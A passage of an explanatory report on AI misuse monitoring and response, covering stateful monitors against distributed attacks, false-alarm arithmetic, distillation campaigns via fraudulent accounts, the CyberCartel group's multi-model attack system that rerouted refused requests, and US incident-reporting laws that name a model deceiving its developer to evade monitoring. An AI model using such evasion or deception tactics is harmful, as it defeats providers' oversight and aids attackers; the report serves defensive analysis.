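O(…) means that the amount of computation grows in proportion to what is in the brackets. The first term is the computation for the standard monitor, which they treat as constant. The second is for comparing the request with Mₜ cluster centres, each a list of d numbers, and then sorting the results. C is the computation the language model needs to read the evidence, and qₜ is 1 if the model reads it and 0 if it doesn't.

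Comparing a new request with clusters takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier session. Suppose each vector has 1,000 numbers, and a million earlier sessions form 10,000 clusters. Comparing the request with every session would take a billion multiplications, while comparing it with the cluster centres would take ten million. Rebuilding the clusters from scratch for each request would take about a million billion.

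### How well it worked

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues hid their distributed attacks in simulated traffic. The harmless conversations came from collections of coding and web tasks, and outnumbered the harmful ones by 10 to 1 or 100 to 1. At 100 to 1, for example, 272 harmful conversations would be mixed with 27,200 harmless ones. They used 50 attacks and repeated the test five times with different harmless traffic.

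An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. The false positive rate was the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused something.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
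| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |

According to Brown and colleagues, the standard monitor needed a false positive rate of 9.01% to match the 85% in the last row.

The stateful monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. At 100 to 1, the attacker's agents took 25.4 harmful steps before detection, compared with 37.2 under the standard monitor. Part of this difference reflects the stateful monitor's higher detection rate (85.0%, compared with 68.3%), because the researchers gave each missed attack a detection time equal to its full length. It is therefore unclear how much sooner the stateful monitor caught attacks that both monitors found.

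The stateful monitor added little delay to about 99% of requests, because they needed only the steps that take little compute. The remaining 1% or so had to wait for the language model to read the evidence.

Brown and colleagues say that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. Their detection rates don't show this clearly. The monitor led by 6 to 12 percentage points when harmless traffic outnumbered attack traffic 10 to 1, and by about 11 at 100 to 1, at different false positive rates. But catching a similar share of attacks did disrupt a larger share of harmless conversations. At 10 to 1, the monitor could catch 81 to 87% of attacks while disrupting at most about 3% of harmless conversations, and at 100 to 1 it disrupted 4.3% to catch 85%. A real provider's ratio is probably far higher than 100 to 1.

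Real traffic also includes professional security testers, whose requests may look much more like an attack than ordinary coding does. This could raise the false positive rate. But both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that is now quite old, and a newer model might make fewer mistakes.

The researchers also had six people attack successive versions of the monitor for two months, making more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user identities. As related material accumulated in other sessions, the monitor became more likely to flag a harmful request. This was true even for testers who were only trying to trick the model into helping and weren't splitting up a task, because they tended to reuse their attempts under new identities.

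### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if misuse is rare. Suppose a provider has a million sessions, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor catches 80% of the harmful sessions and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, far better than any rate in the table. It will raise 80 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones:

80 ÷ (80 + 1,000) ≈ 7%

So about 7% of alarms are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, or one false alarm per 12,500 harmless sessions.

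The problem would be much worse at the rates Brown and colleagues measured. A monitor that caught 65.8% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flagged 1.47% of the rest would raise 66 correct alarms and about 14,700 false ones, so about one alarm in 220 would be correct. The comparison is rough because their detection rate is for whole attacks, not single sessions, but a more careful calculation would hardly change the conclusion.

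Pramod and colleagues allowed a false positive rate of up to 10%, which would mean nearly 100,000 false alarms here. They considered a stricter limit of 2%, but most of their main Gemma 4 monitors had no setting that met it.

Whether 7% is good enough depends on what the provider does with an alarm. If it closed every flagged account, it would punish more than 12 innocent customers for each guilty one. If an employee spent ten minutes checking each of the 1,080 alarms, the work would take 180 hours, which a large company could easily staff. The monitor has reduced a million sessions to about a thousand while keeping most of the harmful ones. Checking 14,700 alarms by hand is much harder to justify when only 66 of them are correct.

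### Combining weak signals

A provider can reduce false alarms by combining several pieces of evidence. The calculation is easiest with odds. In the example, the odds that a random session is harmful are about 1 to 10,000. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more common that evidence is in harmful sessions than in harmless ones:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

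Suppose a signal appears in 50% of harmful sessions and 5% of harmless ones. The signal might be that the account is a day old, or that its requests closely resemble those of another new account. The likelihood ratio is 10, so one such signal raises the odds that a session is harmful from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the signals are independent, four of them multiply the odds by 10,000, which makes the session as likely to be harmful as not.

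As with canaries, signals that tend to occur together add much less evidence. Suppose the first signal still has a likelihood ratio of 10, but among sessions that have the earlier signals, each further signal appears in half of the harmful sessions and a quarter of the harmless ones. Each further signal then has a likelihood ratio of only 2.

| Signals present | Chance of harm if signals are independent | Chance of harm if signals are correlated |
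|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 9% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 91% | 1.6% |

With four independent signals, only about 6 of the 100 harmful sessions would show all four. That may not matter much if the 100 sessions belong to one operation, because an investigator who finds those six can use them to look for the rest.

Harmless accounts often send similar requests. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) gives two examples: hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts send near-identical requests from several accounts. A monitor that looks for unusually similar accounts will therefore always find some, and it can recognise an operation only if the operation stands out more than the most distinctive group of ordinary users at the time.

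Khilar tested this on real chat logs by adding 50 accounts that worked together to copy a model's abilities, each sending about as many messages as a typical user. Monitors that examined one account at a time caught essentially none of these campaigns. A monitor that compared accounts caught the simplest ones in 86 to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. But in about 80% of weeks, one version also flagged a harmless group that was testing the model from a few accounts, so a company evaluating a model before buying it may look just like one copying it.

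However good its monitor is, a provider's limit on false alarms also limits how often it can catch an operation that looks like harmless use. Suppose a harmless group behaves exactly like the operation in a share π of weeks. If the provider accepts false alarms in at most a share α of weeks, it can catch the operation at most α/π of the time. If α is 1% and π is 20%, the provider can catch it at most 5% of the time. Without accepting more false alarms, the provider can do better only by finding a feature that distinguishes the operation from the harmless group.

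Khilar used only the text of the messages, and detection generally weakens when the accounts share no signal that links them. The 50 accounts also made up at least 14% of all accounts in each test. When the share was 2.5% or less, no detector was both reliable and able to keep false alarms low. At a large provider, even an operation with thousands of accounts may make up a much smaller share than that.

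The monitor was more useful when the provider already knew some of the accounts. Given 30% of them, it could find 96 to 100% of the whole group. This is a best case, because Khilar assumed the provider knew the group's size and set the thresholds with knowledge of the test data. Still, the result suggests that comparing messages may be better for extending an investigation than for starting one.

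### The campaign Anthropic attributes to Alibaba

*Distillation* means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Developers often do it legitimately, but Anthropic doesn't allow others to copy Claude this way. A single request may be harmless, so a provider has to look at who is sending the requests and what happens to the answers.

Anthropic says that operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba ran the largest distillation campaign it has measured, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At its peak, the campaign made nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A legitimate company's software could easily send that many, so volume alone doesn't prove that an account is fraudulent. The operators' system also added the same fixed text to every request, which should have made the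 accounts unusually easy to connect, although Anthropic doesn't say that it found them this way.

Other campaigns in the same report would have been much harder to spot from request volume. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi chatbot, allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 accounts. The requests were written by real people, and each account sent fewer than six a day on average. Khilar expects that a monitor that reads only the requests may be unable to detect this kind of campaign at all.

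Anthropic evidently had other evidence. It says it uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to find accounts that belong to *proxy services*, which resell access to its models through false identities and stolen keys. It then tries to identify the organisation behind the activity instead of banning the accounts one by one. When it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts in the Alibaba campaign, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. The speed of the move is evidence that both pools served the same customer.

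But linked accounts don't always belong to one operation. Some accounts in Alibaba's two pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies used the same proxy services. In another case, Anthropic investigated an account whose logins came through the same servers as a banned group of accounts. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. A shared server may therefore show only that two people bought access from the same supplier.

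The number of accounts in an operation also depends on how the provider counts. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier letter in which Anthropic reported 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts in the Alibaba campaign between 22 April and 5 June. The September report has over five times as many exchanges but mentions only 3,500 accounts. These may be only the accounts active around the peak, but Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. The campaign must also have grown quickly after early June, unless Anthropic later attributed more of the earlier traffic to it.

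Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the letter. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters report on the September figures, contains no reply from the company either. On 9 September, the day before Anthropic published its report, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected a broader US advisory that accused Alibaba and other Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes a ministry spokesperson who called the allegations groundless and distillation a common practice. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* also describes distillation as widespread, and says it is not illegal, but that doesn't settle whether someone used fraudulent accounts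 to do it.

Anthropic competes with Alibaba and has a commercial interest in stopping others from copying Claude. It can count exchanges on its own servers, so the total is probably fairly reliable if it grouped the accounts correctly. Outsiders have much less reason to be confident about the link to Alibaba. Anthropic says it has high confidence in that link but has not published enough evidence for anyone else to check it.

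### What this costs in privacy

A stateful monitor has to compare everybody's conversations to find one hidden operation. Brown and colleagues' design turns each request into a vector and clusters it with similar requests from other users. It keeps excerpts from the more suspicious sessions, and the language model may read several people's excerpts to judge one request. A student who does legal hacking exercises could have her conversations reread whenever somebody else's request is placed in the same cluster.

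Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor is a "surveillance mechanism over user interactions". They also found that monitors often raise false alarms. In one test, the agent refused to help as soon as the conversation reached its first harmful step, but monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48% of these conversations on most models. An employee might then read a private conversation in which the agent had refused to help.

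The people affected may not be the provider's customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi fed their own users' conversations into Claude, including the names, email addresses and company data of hundreds of people. Many of them probably did not know that Anthropic would receive their messages. If Anthropic's account is right, the companies that forwarded the messages are to blame, but Anthropic's investigators still had to examine some of them to find out what was happening.

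A provider could reduce the intrusion by keeping text only from suspicious sessions, deleting it after a short time, and storing just vectors and scores for everyone else. This would help somewhat, but a vector isn't anonymous, because it preserves what the text was about, which is what makes it useful. Quick deletion also makes it harder to recognise an operation that runs slowly over several months.

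A provider could instead start with accounts that already look suspicious for other reasons and compare messages only to find their associates. Khilar's results suggest that this may also work better than searching all messages. But the initial suspicion usually comes from payment details, network addresses and similar records, so the provider would read fewer conversations but examine more personal data of other kinds.

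The provider could also restrict the search to a few serious harms. Brown and colleagues' monitor searches only for hacking, but its clustering would work just as well for finding people planning a strike or criticising a government. The rules that Chocron and colleagues propose for canary searches would also be sensible here.

An operation is hardest to recognise under *zero data retention*, an arrangement in which the provider doesn't store the content of a customer's requests. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to want this, but it prevents the provider from comparing those conversations with later ones. Anthropic found that a platform for life scientists in countries Anthropic doesn't serve had used such an arrangement to hide what its users were asking. Anthropic banned the accounts linked to the platform in May 2026, but users continued to reach Claude through partners that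 had zero data retention. Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biology requires keeping at least some data. A provider could instead reserve zero data retention for customers it has vetted, but in this case the partners would also have had to vet their own users.

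## How can misuse be stopped when its source is only partly known?

A provider that can't tell which accounts belong to an attacker can still restrict every account that might be the attacker's. The less it knows about the source, the more innocent customers it generally has to restrict.

O'Brien and colleagues list five kinds of restriction that an AI company can place on a model after release. They were mainly worried about catastrophes, such as a model helping someone to design a pathogen, but a company can use the same restrictions against a hacking group. All five require the company to control access to the model, so they don't work on an open-weight model that someone runs themselves. The table uses their kinds and examples. Its other columns are rough inferences from how each restriction works.

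| Restriction | Example | What the company must know | Speed | Who suffers by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Ban some accounts, or admit only approved ones | Which accounts are harmful, or which are safe | Minutes for a known account; an approved list takes preparation | Owners of stolen keys; honest customers who aren't on the list |
| Frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour | That the misuse needs many requests | Minutes | Anyone who runs a busy agent |
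| Capabilities | Filter dangerous answers | What harmful requests or answers look like | Immediate for an existing filter; much longer if the model needs retraining | People whose work resembles an attack, such as defenders |
| Uses | Forbid certain applications | What customers do with the answers | Slow, because someone has to investigate | Customers whose work resembles a forbidden use |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model | Only that the model is involved | Hours or less, with a plan | Everyone who depends on the model |

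### From banning an account to withdrawing a model

Banning accounts harms few innocent people, but the company has to find every account. During Anthropic's ten-day investigation of GTG-1002, the group could presumably keep using the accounts that Anthropic had not yet found.

Anthropic now also bans some accounts on weaker evidence than a link to a particular campaign. According to Ankura (2026), it bans accounts that belong to resellers or come from regions it doesn't serve if they fail verification. But a student who bought cheap access from a reseller, without knowing that Anthropic forbids this, would lose that access too.

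A filter needs no information about the sender, so it works on every account at once, including accounts with stolen keys. But it can't distinguish an attacker from a defender who sends the same text. For this reason, the safeguards of hosted models blocked Hugging Face's requests when it was investigating the attack on its own systems.

Some capability restrictions apply to everyone, so they work without the company having to detect misuse or identify its source. Ankura reports that Anthropic encrypts and summarises Claude's internal reasoning to make stolen transcripts less useful for training a rival model. This works even if Anthropic doesn't know who is copying Claude. The drawback is probably small but widespread, since honest developers also see less of how Claude reached an answer. Removing a dangerous ability from the model takes longer, because the company has to change the model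 and then check that the change worked and caused no new problems.

Rules about use are the hardest to enforce against someone who lies. Anthropic forbids training competing models on Claude's answers, but the training happens on other companies' computers. The rule mainly restrains honest customers and gives Anthropic grounds to ban dishonest ones once it finds them by other means.

Withdrawing a model requires the least knowledge of where the misuse comes from. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours in 2016 because of its offensive messages, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model that made things up, after three days in 2022. O'Brien and colleagues point out that hardly any other products depended on these models after so short a time. They expect companies to become less willing to withdraw a model as more customers build on it. Some contracts also promise customers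 a minimum level of service, which could push a company to restore a dangerous model too early. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend writing exceptions into contracts beforehand.

A shutdown is fast only if somebody on duty has the authority to order it. In one of the paper's invented cases, a model starts to misbehave at one in the morning. An automatic limit cuts off most customers, and the leader of the night team later shuts the model down completely without waking the chief executive. Automatic limits have precedents in finance, where software can do great damage before anyone reacts. In 2012, a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. But false alarms could trigger an automatic limit and cut off customers unnecessarily, so the paper recommends low thresholds for mild restrictions and high ones for shutdown.

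### Approving users in advance

Instead of trying to identify harmful customers, a provider can identify those it has good reason to trust and give them abilities that it withholds from everyone else. This is often called *tiered access*, or *verified access* if customers must first prove their identity or profession. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list a similar idea, "structured access", among the ways to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, and they see no technological obstacle to it.

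Anthropic already distinguishes between customers in a small way. Ankura describes a control that stops new API accounts from editing Claude's instructions and tools to make it reveal its reasoning. An account's age is weak evidence of honesty, but it is easy to check and doesn't require customers to show identification.

Verified access is especially relevant to security work, where the same request can come from a criminal or from a company testing its own defences. Attackers often claim to be authorised testers, and a model can't check this from the text of a conversation. With verified access, the provider checks the claim when it approves the account. If providers had approved Hugging Face's security team in advance, the team might have been able to use hosted models during its investigation. Approval that took a week would have been little help, since the company needed to analyse the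 attack immediately.

The main weakness of limiting access to approved customers is that their accounts become worth stealing. O'Brien and colleagues consider this in another invented case, where attackers use one company's leaked model to get past the filters of another company's more capable model, which then gives out dangerous biological information. The second company considers keeping its model available to approved customers, but decides that the attackers could probably break into those customers' accounts. It withdraws the model completely until it has trained its defences against the leaked one.

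Approval also favours established organisations. A bank's security department can easily prove what it does, while a student or an independent researcher who reports flaws in her spare time may have no employer to vouch for her. The provider could let such people use the model on a few of their own test systems, but it would have to verify who owns those systems.

### An hourly limit for an unknown attacker

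In O'Brien and colleagues' story about agents that hunt for chip secrets, an AI company raises its hourly limit on prompts at customers' request. Agents had been using up their allowance within several minutes and waiting for the rest of the hour. The higher limit makes them practical, and start-ups quickly build products on them. Journalists then reveal that opposition forces are using such agents to destabilise the government of a small country. Around the same time, it emerges that the network of agents hunting for chip secrets is stealing trade secrets, and nobody knows who is prompting it.

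The company's security team learns about the campaigns from the press. It follows a plan prepared for such cases and restores an hourly limit for everyone except safety-critical customers it had already approved, such as emergency services and energy companies. It contacts other safety-critical customers to discuss backup systems, and it informs government agencies and other AI companies. The company takes several months to identify the attackers and add more targeted restrictions, then lifts the limit.

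The limit would slow both campaigns even if nobody knew who ran them, and it would also slow accounts that the company had not linked to either one. It would be much less effective against a weaker agent that consults a stronger hosted model only occasionally. At 10 requests an hour, an agent that sends all of its 2,000 steps to the provider would need more than eight days. The bird-record agent, which runs a small model locally and sends the hosted model only 100 questions, would finish in about ten hours.

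A limit on each account would also hinder an attacker less if they had many accounts. The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba averaged about 36 exchanges an hour per account at its peak, so a limit of 40 an hour would have let most of this traffic through if it was spread evenly. The accounts that Moonshot allegedly used sent far too few requests for an hourly limit to affect them.

The restored limit would do nothing about trade secrets the agents had already copied, or about agents that switched to another company's model. It would also come late, because the company in the story acts only after journalists publish their findings, when the campaigns have presumably been running for a while.

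This would slow ordinary users down considerably. If an agent used up the old allowance in five minutes, it would have to wait 55 minutes after each burst, so a job that took an hour of continuous work would now take just over 11 hours. If 20,000 customers exceeded the limit and 20 of them were involved in the campaigns, the company would spend several months slowing down 999 innocent customers for each harmful one. Many of the start-ups might fail or move to a competitor with no limit.

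A general limit may still be the right decision for the first few days, when the company knows almost nothing and the harm is serious. Slowing an account down is also much milder than closing it. But the case for a general limit weakens as the investigation proceeds. The company could fairly soon exempt customers with a long record of harmless use, or limit only accounts that behaved like the known agents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies could also offer refunds or credits, and should work out these costs in advance so that the expense doesn't discourage them from acting.

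### CyberCartel

In October 2026, three AI companies faced a real case of this kind. CyberCartel is a criminal group whose members have attacked Latin American financial institutions for more than a decade. *CARLIY0S*, published by the security company Straiker on 21 October, describes how the group moved from manual hacking to a system that used Claude, xAI's Grok and Moonshot's Kimi. The system was built on PentAGI, a public attack framework. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had named PentAGI as an example of software that gives anyone who downloads it much of what GTG-1002 had to build.

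Agents based on Grok gathered information. Four Claude-based agents debated targets and ways to attack them, and an arbiter made the final decision. DonanımHaber's *Hackerlar yapay zekayı kullanarak yüzlerce bankayı hedef aldı* adds that another Claude model coordinated the whole operation through Cursor, a programming application.

Straiker's headline mentions attacks on more than 400 banks and financial institutions. Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* explains that this is the number targeted, and that the group didn't necessarily get into all of them. DonanımHaber reports that the research gives no figure for how many institutions the group entered or how much money it took. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* claims that the group stole passwords and details from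 over 400 institutions, but the other accounts don't support this.

There is better evidence that the group stole data. On 24 September, Straiker obtained a copy of the group's database, which held 4,493 records, including 2,911 email addresses and 903 account numbers. These counts don't reveal the number of victims, and a single breach could have produced most of the records. The group also had more than 270 reports on weaknesses in its targets' systems, but the reports don't show that it exploited them. The news outlet The Information examined records of sensitive data stolen from one institution. It is therefore reasonable to believe that at least one breach occurred, and probably several, but any more precise claim would be a guess.

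Straiker sells security products for AI agents, including a "kill switch", so it benefits if such attacks seem alarming. It also hasn't named the banks. Infobae's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026) cautions that the accusations and the extent of the damage still need independent confirmation.

Accounts of the AI companies' response differ. Infobae and Business Today report that Anthropic revoked a compromised credential the group had used to access Claude, while xAI was still investigating. SBS News' *AI 에이전트, 중남미 금융사 400곳 자동 해킹*, which draws on The Information, reports that Anthropic and others blocked the hackers as soon as they received Straiker's findings. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic had already blocked the group, that the company behind Grok was still working on it, and that Straiker had been unable to reach Moonshot. The reports agree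 that Anthropic acted, and most suggest that the group could still use at least one other company's model when the story came out.

The group had prepared for refusals. When Claude refused a request, the system passed it to Kimi, and if Kimi also refused, it used attack code that the group had written in advance. When Anthropic revoked the credential, the effect on the group was similar to a permanent refusal by Claude. It probably disrupted the group more than a single refusal would, because Claude also chose between the plans and coordinated the other agents. It is unclear whether the credential also covered the Claude model that the group reached through Cursor. DonanımHaber notes that nobody knows whether the group could continue through other accounts.

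The other four kinds of restriction would have had mixed results. An hourly limit might have slowed the debates between Claude agents, but nobody has published how many requests they made. Capability restrictions evidently had some effect, since the models refused some requests. Verified access might have blocked more, because the group posed as authorised testers. Forbidding attacks on banks would have achieved little, as the group was already breaking the law. Withdrawing Claude entirely would have cut off all its customers to deprive the group of one of its three models. The group had been robbing banks since at least 2012, before any of these models existed.

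Timing may have mattered as much as the choice of restriction. SBS News reports that Straiker sent its findings to the AI companies the week before publication. If the companies hadn't heard earlier, about three weeks passed between the day Straiker copied the database and the day Anthropic could act on it. Anthropic seems to have blocked the credential quickly once it knew which one to look for.

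If all three companies had acted on the same day, the group would have been left with its own code and whatever models it could find elsewhere. Coordinating this would have required a reliable way to contact all three. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts in AI and security which projects deserved priority. The experts ranked shared plans for responding to AI security incidents third for cost-effectiveness, and better systems for sharing information about incidents second for importance. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that could profit from the recommendations, though the ranking came from the experts. O'Brien and colleagues had recommended both measures in 2023, and the experts still listed them as work to be done.

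### Did safeguards protect the strongest models?

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse seems to contain good news about capability restrictions. Its cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case of distillation, none involved the more capable Fable or Mythos. In the section on hacking, Anthropic says it found no malicious activity on either model and mentions safeguards that greatly reduce the ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks.

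We would expect this if the safeguards worked. An attacker who kept getting refusals from the strongest model would probably go back to a weaker one that helped more often. The distillation case also fits, because requests meant for copying a model can look harmless and safeguards against hacking wouldn't stop them. It also shows that at least one group that wanted to misuse these models could get access to one.

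But attackers also had less time to misuse the strongest models. The report covers nine months, from December 2025 to August 2026, and Anthropic announced Mythos only in 2026. Suppose the report had 20 comparable cases, spread evenly over that period, and that without safeguards attackers would have chosen the strongest model in 10% of cases whenever it was available. If it had been available for all nine months, the chance of seeing no such case would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. With only three months of availability, the chance would be about 51%, so the absence of such cases would be very little evidence that safeguards had worked.

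The result depends heavily on how attractive the model would be to attackers. If they would have chosen it half the time, the chance of seeing no case in three months would fall below 3%, and the safeguards would be a much better explanation. Attackers have reasons to want the best model, but it may cost more, and many were doing well enough with older ones. In Anthropic's Russian espionage case, for example, the attackers stole hundreds of gigabytes of data without using any of the strongest models.

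The third possibility is that someone misused Fable or Mythos and Anthropic didn't notice. Anthropic can only report what it finds, and it selected these cases because they were notable or new. The CyberCartel case is a small independent check, because Straiker worked from the group's own files. Straiker found Claude Sonnet and Opus, and Tom's Hardware notes that the group doesn't appear to have used Mythos. This makes undetected misuse somewhat less likely, but CyberCartel is only one group, and perhaps not a very careful one.

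The safeguards probably helped, but we can't tell from Anthropic's statement how much. It would help to know how many of the accounts Anthropic banned for hacking had tried the strongest models first, and how often those models refused. Even if the safeguards on the strongest models had been perfect, attackers could still have used Sonnet and Opus, which were good enough for every hacking case in the report.

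### What cloud companies can add

An AI company can cut off access to its model, but the scaffold, the stolen files and sometimes a second model may be on machines rented from somebody else. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates in Anthropic's report rented ten machines from Amazon's cloud service and used them to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. Anthropic could stop Claude from helping the affiliate, but only Amazon or the affiliate could easily switch off the machines.

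A cloud company can shut down a misused AI system on its servers without knowing who operates it. O'Brien and colleagues compare this to websites that sell illegal drugs. Their operators often remain anonymous, but a hosting company can still shut down the servers. The same approach works for an open-weight model on rented hardware, where there is no AI company that could refuse a user's harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues propose a direct line between police and cloud companies for this purpose.

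Cloud companies have less precise tools than AI companies. They can shut down a machine or cut off a customer, but they can't usually make a model refuse one kind of request and answer the rest. Before they can act, someone has to trace the harm to the right cloud company. If an attacker has hijacked a business's cloud account, shutting down everything in it would harm the victim, and could stop an online shop or a hospital's booking system.

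A cloud company would also struggle to notice most of this misuse by itself. O'Brien and colleagues suggest closer checks on new customers who rent very large amounts of computing, such as more than 1,000 chips for three months. These checks might catch someone running a powerful model for thousands of users, but they would miss ten ordinary machines that download apps.

Barnett and colleagues consider much stronger controls, which governments could use to halt dangerous AI work. They think existing technology is good enough to monitor or restrict computing in data centres, but that not even working prototypes exist for home computers. They also expect it to be very hard to stop people from using a powerful model once its parameters are public. Cloud companies can therefore help contain an open-weight model only while it runs on their machines, and an attacker might move it elsewhere.

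### What a shutdown leaves behind

Even if every AI company had cut off CyberCartel on the same day, the group would still have had its database of passwords and account numbers, which it could use or sell without AI. DonanımHaber reports that researchers also recorded six *backdoors*, hidden ways to get back into a system. A backdoor keeps working until somebody finds and removes it, whatever happens to the model that helped create it.

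Attackers can also finish a theft well before their accounts are banned. In one case in Anthropic's report, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Another attacker went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. If finding the accounts takes ten days, as it did with GTG-1002, a ban will mostly prevent later thefts, which still helps a lot when a group attacks many victims in a row.

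O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about dangerous biological information. If a user has already circulated a design for a pathogen, closing the account can't contain it, though restrictions on the model may stop other people from getting the same help. The same is true of stolen data. One group took more than a terabyte from a technology company and put the material on a public website to pressure the company into paying, and no restriction on Claude could have brought it back.

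Withdrawing attack software has had even less effect than withdrawing a model would. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers had identified 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet. They first saw 7,596 of them, or 90%, after ARTEX's developer had removed the code from GitHub. The researchers counted internet addresses, so a panel that moved to a new address might count twice. Publicity about the attacks may also have introduced new users to ARTEX. Still, removing the code didn't stop the tool from spreading.

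The Chinese security company ThreatBook has since discontinued CyberStrikeAI, the scaffold that attackers used against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) notes that independent copies are still accessible. Such a withdrawal may slow development, since the original authors no longer improve the public version, but anyone with a copy can still use or improve it.

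Most of the remaining work falls to the victims, who have to replace stolen passwords and keys, remove backdoors and repair the weaknesses that let the attackers in. They can do this without knowing who attacked them or which model was involved, but they have to know they are victims. Straiker didn't name the banks, which may have spared them some embarrassment and further attacks. But a customer whose account number is among the 903 in the database can't find that out from the report and has to rely on the bank to tell them.

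## Who must identify users, report incidents and share evidence?

The following attack is hypothetical and set in March 2027, when all the laws described below will be in force. On 1 March, a parcel company in the Netherlands discovers that somebody has copied the records of 200,000 customers. The thief, whose location nobody knows, ran an agent on a server rented from a cloud company in London. The agent mostly used a large California AI developer's model, which it accessed with an API key stolen from an architecture firm in Leeds. For some steps it used an open-weight model that a small company in Texas hosts but did not train. The thief approved each important step, as GTG-1002's operators did.

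The parcel company has to report first. EU data protection law gives it 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to tell the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The UK has the same rule, according to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, so the architects must also report if the thief got personal data along with the key. If the thief took only the key, the architects probably don't have to tell any authority.

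The cloud company probably has no duty to report either, because the thief's server worked as it should. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says in *Report a NIS incident* that digital service providers must report incidents within 72 hours where feasible. Whether an incident must be reported depends on how many users it affects, how long it lasts and how much disruption it causes. The UK government's *Incident reporting* describes a bill that would require a first notice within 24 hours, but a working server would still not count as an incident.

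The parcel company may not know that the thief used AI, so its report may not mention it. The AI developer could easily hear nothing for weeks.

### When an AI developer must report

Three US states have laws that require AI developers to report a "critical safety incident":

- The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The reporting rules come from an amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).
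- The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, takes effect on the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

All three apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they define the incident in almost identical words. It can take four forms:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's parameters, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
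2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of the model causes death or bodily injury.
4. The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

Only the second is likely to cover a customer's cyberattack. It applies only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. For a cyberattack, the model must also have acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The parcel theft meets neither condition.

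None of the three definitions requires the developer to know who the attacker is, so an attack can qualify even if its source is unidentified. The condition about human oversight is harder to apply, because a provider usually can't tell from its logs whether anyone is supervising an agent. If an attack caused $2 billion in damage, the developer might not know whether it had to report it. The condition also seems to exclude the best-documented attacks, whatever damage they cause, because people supervised GTG-1002 and Vapor Panda.

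The laws also differ in when the reporting period begins. In California, a developer has 15 days from "discovering" the incident. The law doesn't define this word, and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises companies to settle on a definition themselves. A company might count from the first credible warning or from the end of its investigation. New York and Illinois leave less room for delay, because their 72 hours start once the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police.

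The maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million per violation in California. In New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In both states, only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue face these penalties, although smaller developers of such large models have the same duty to report.

### The EU's wider definition

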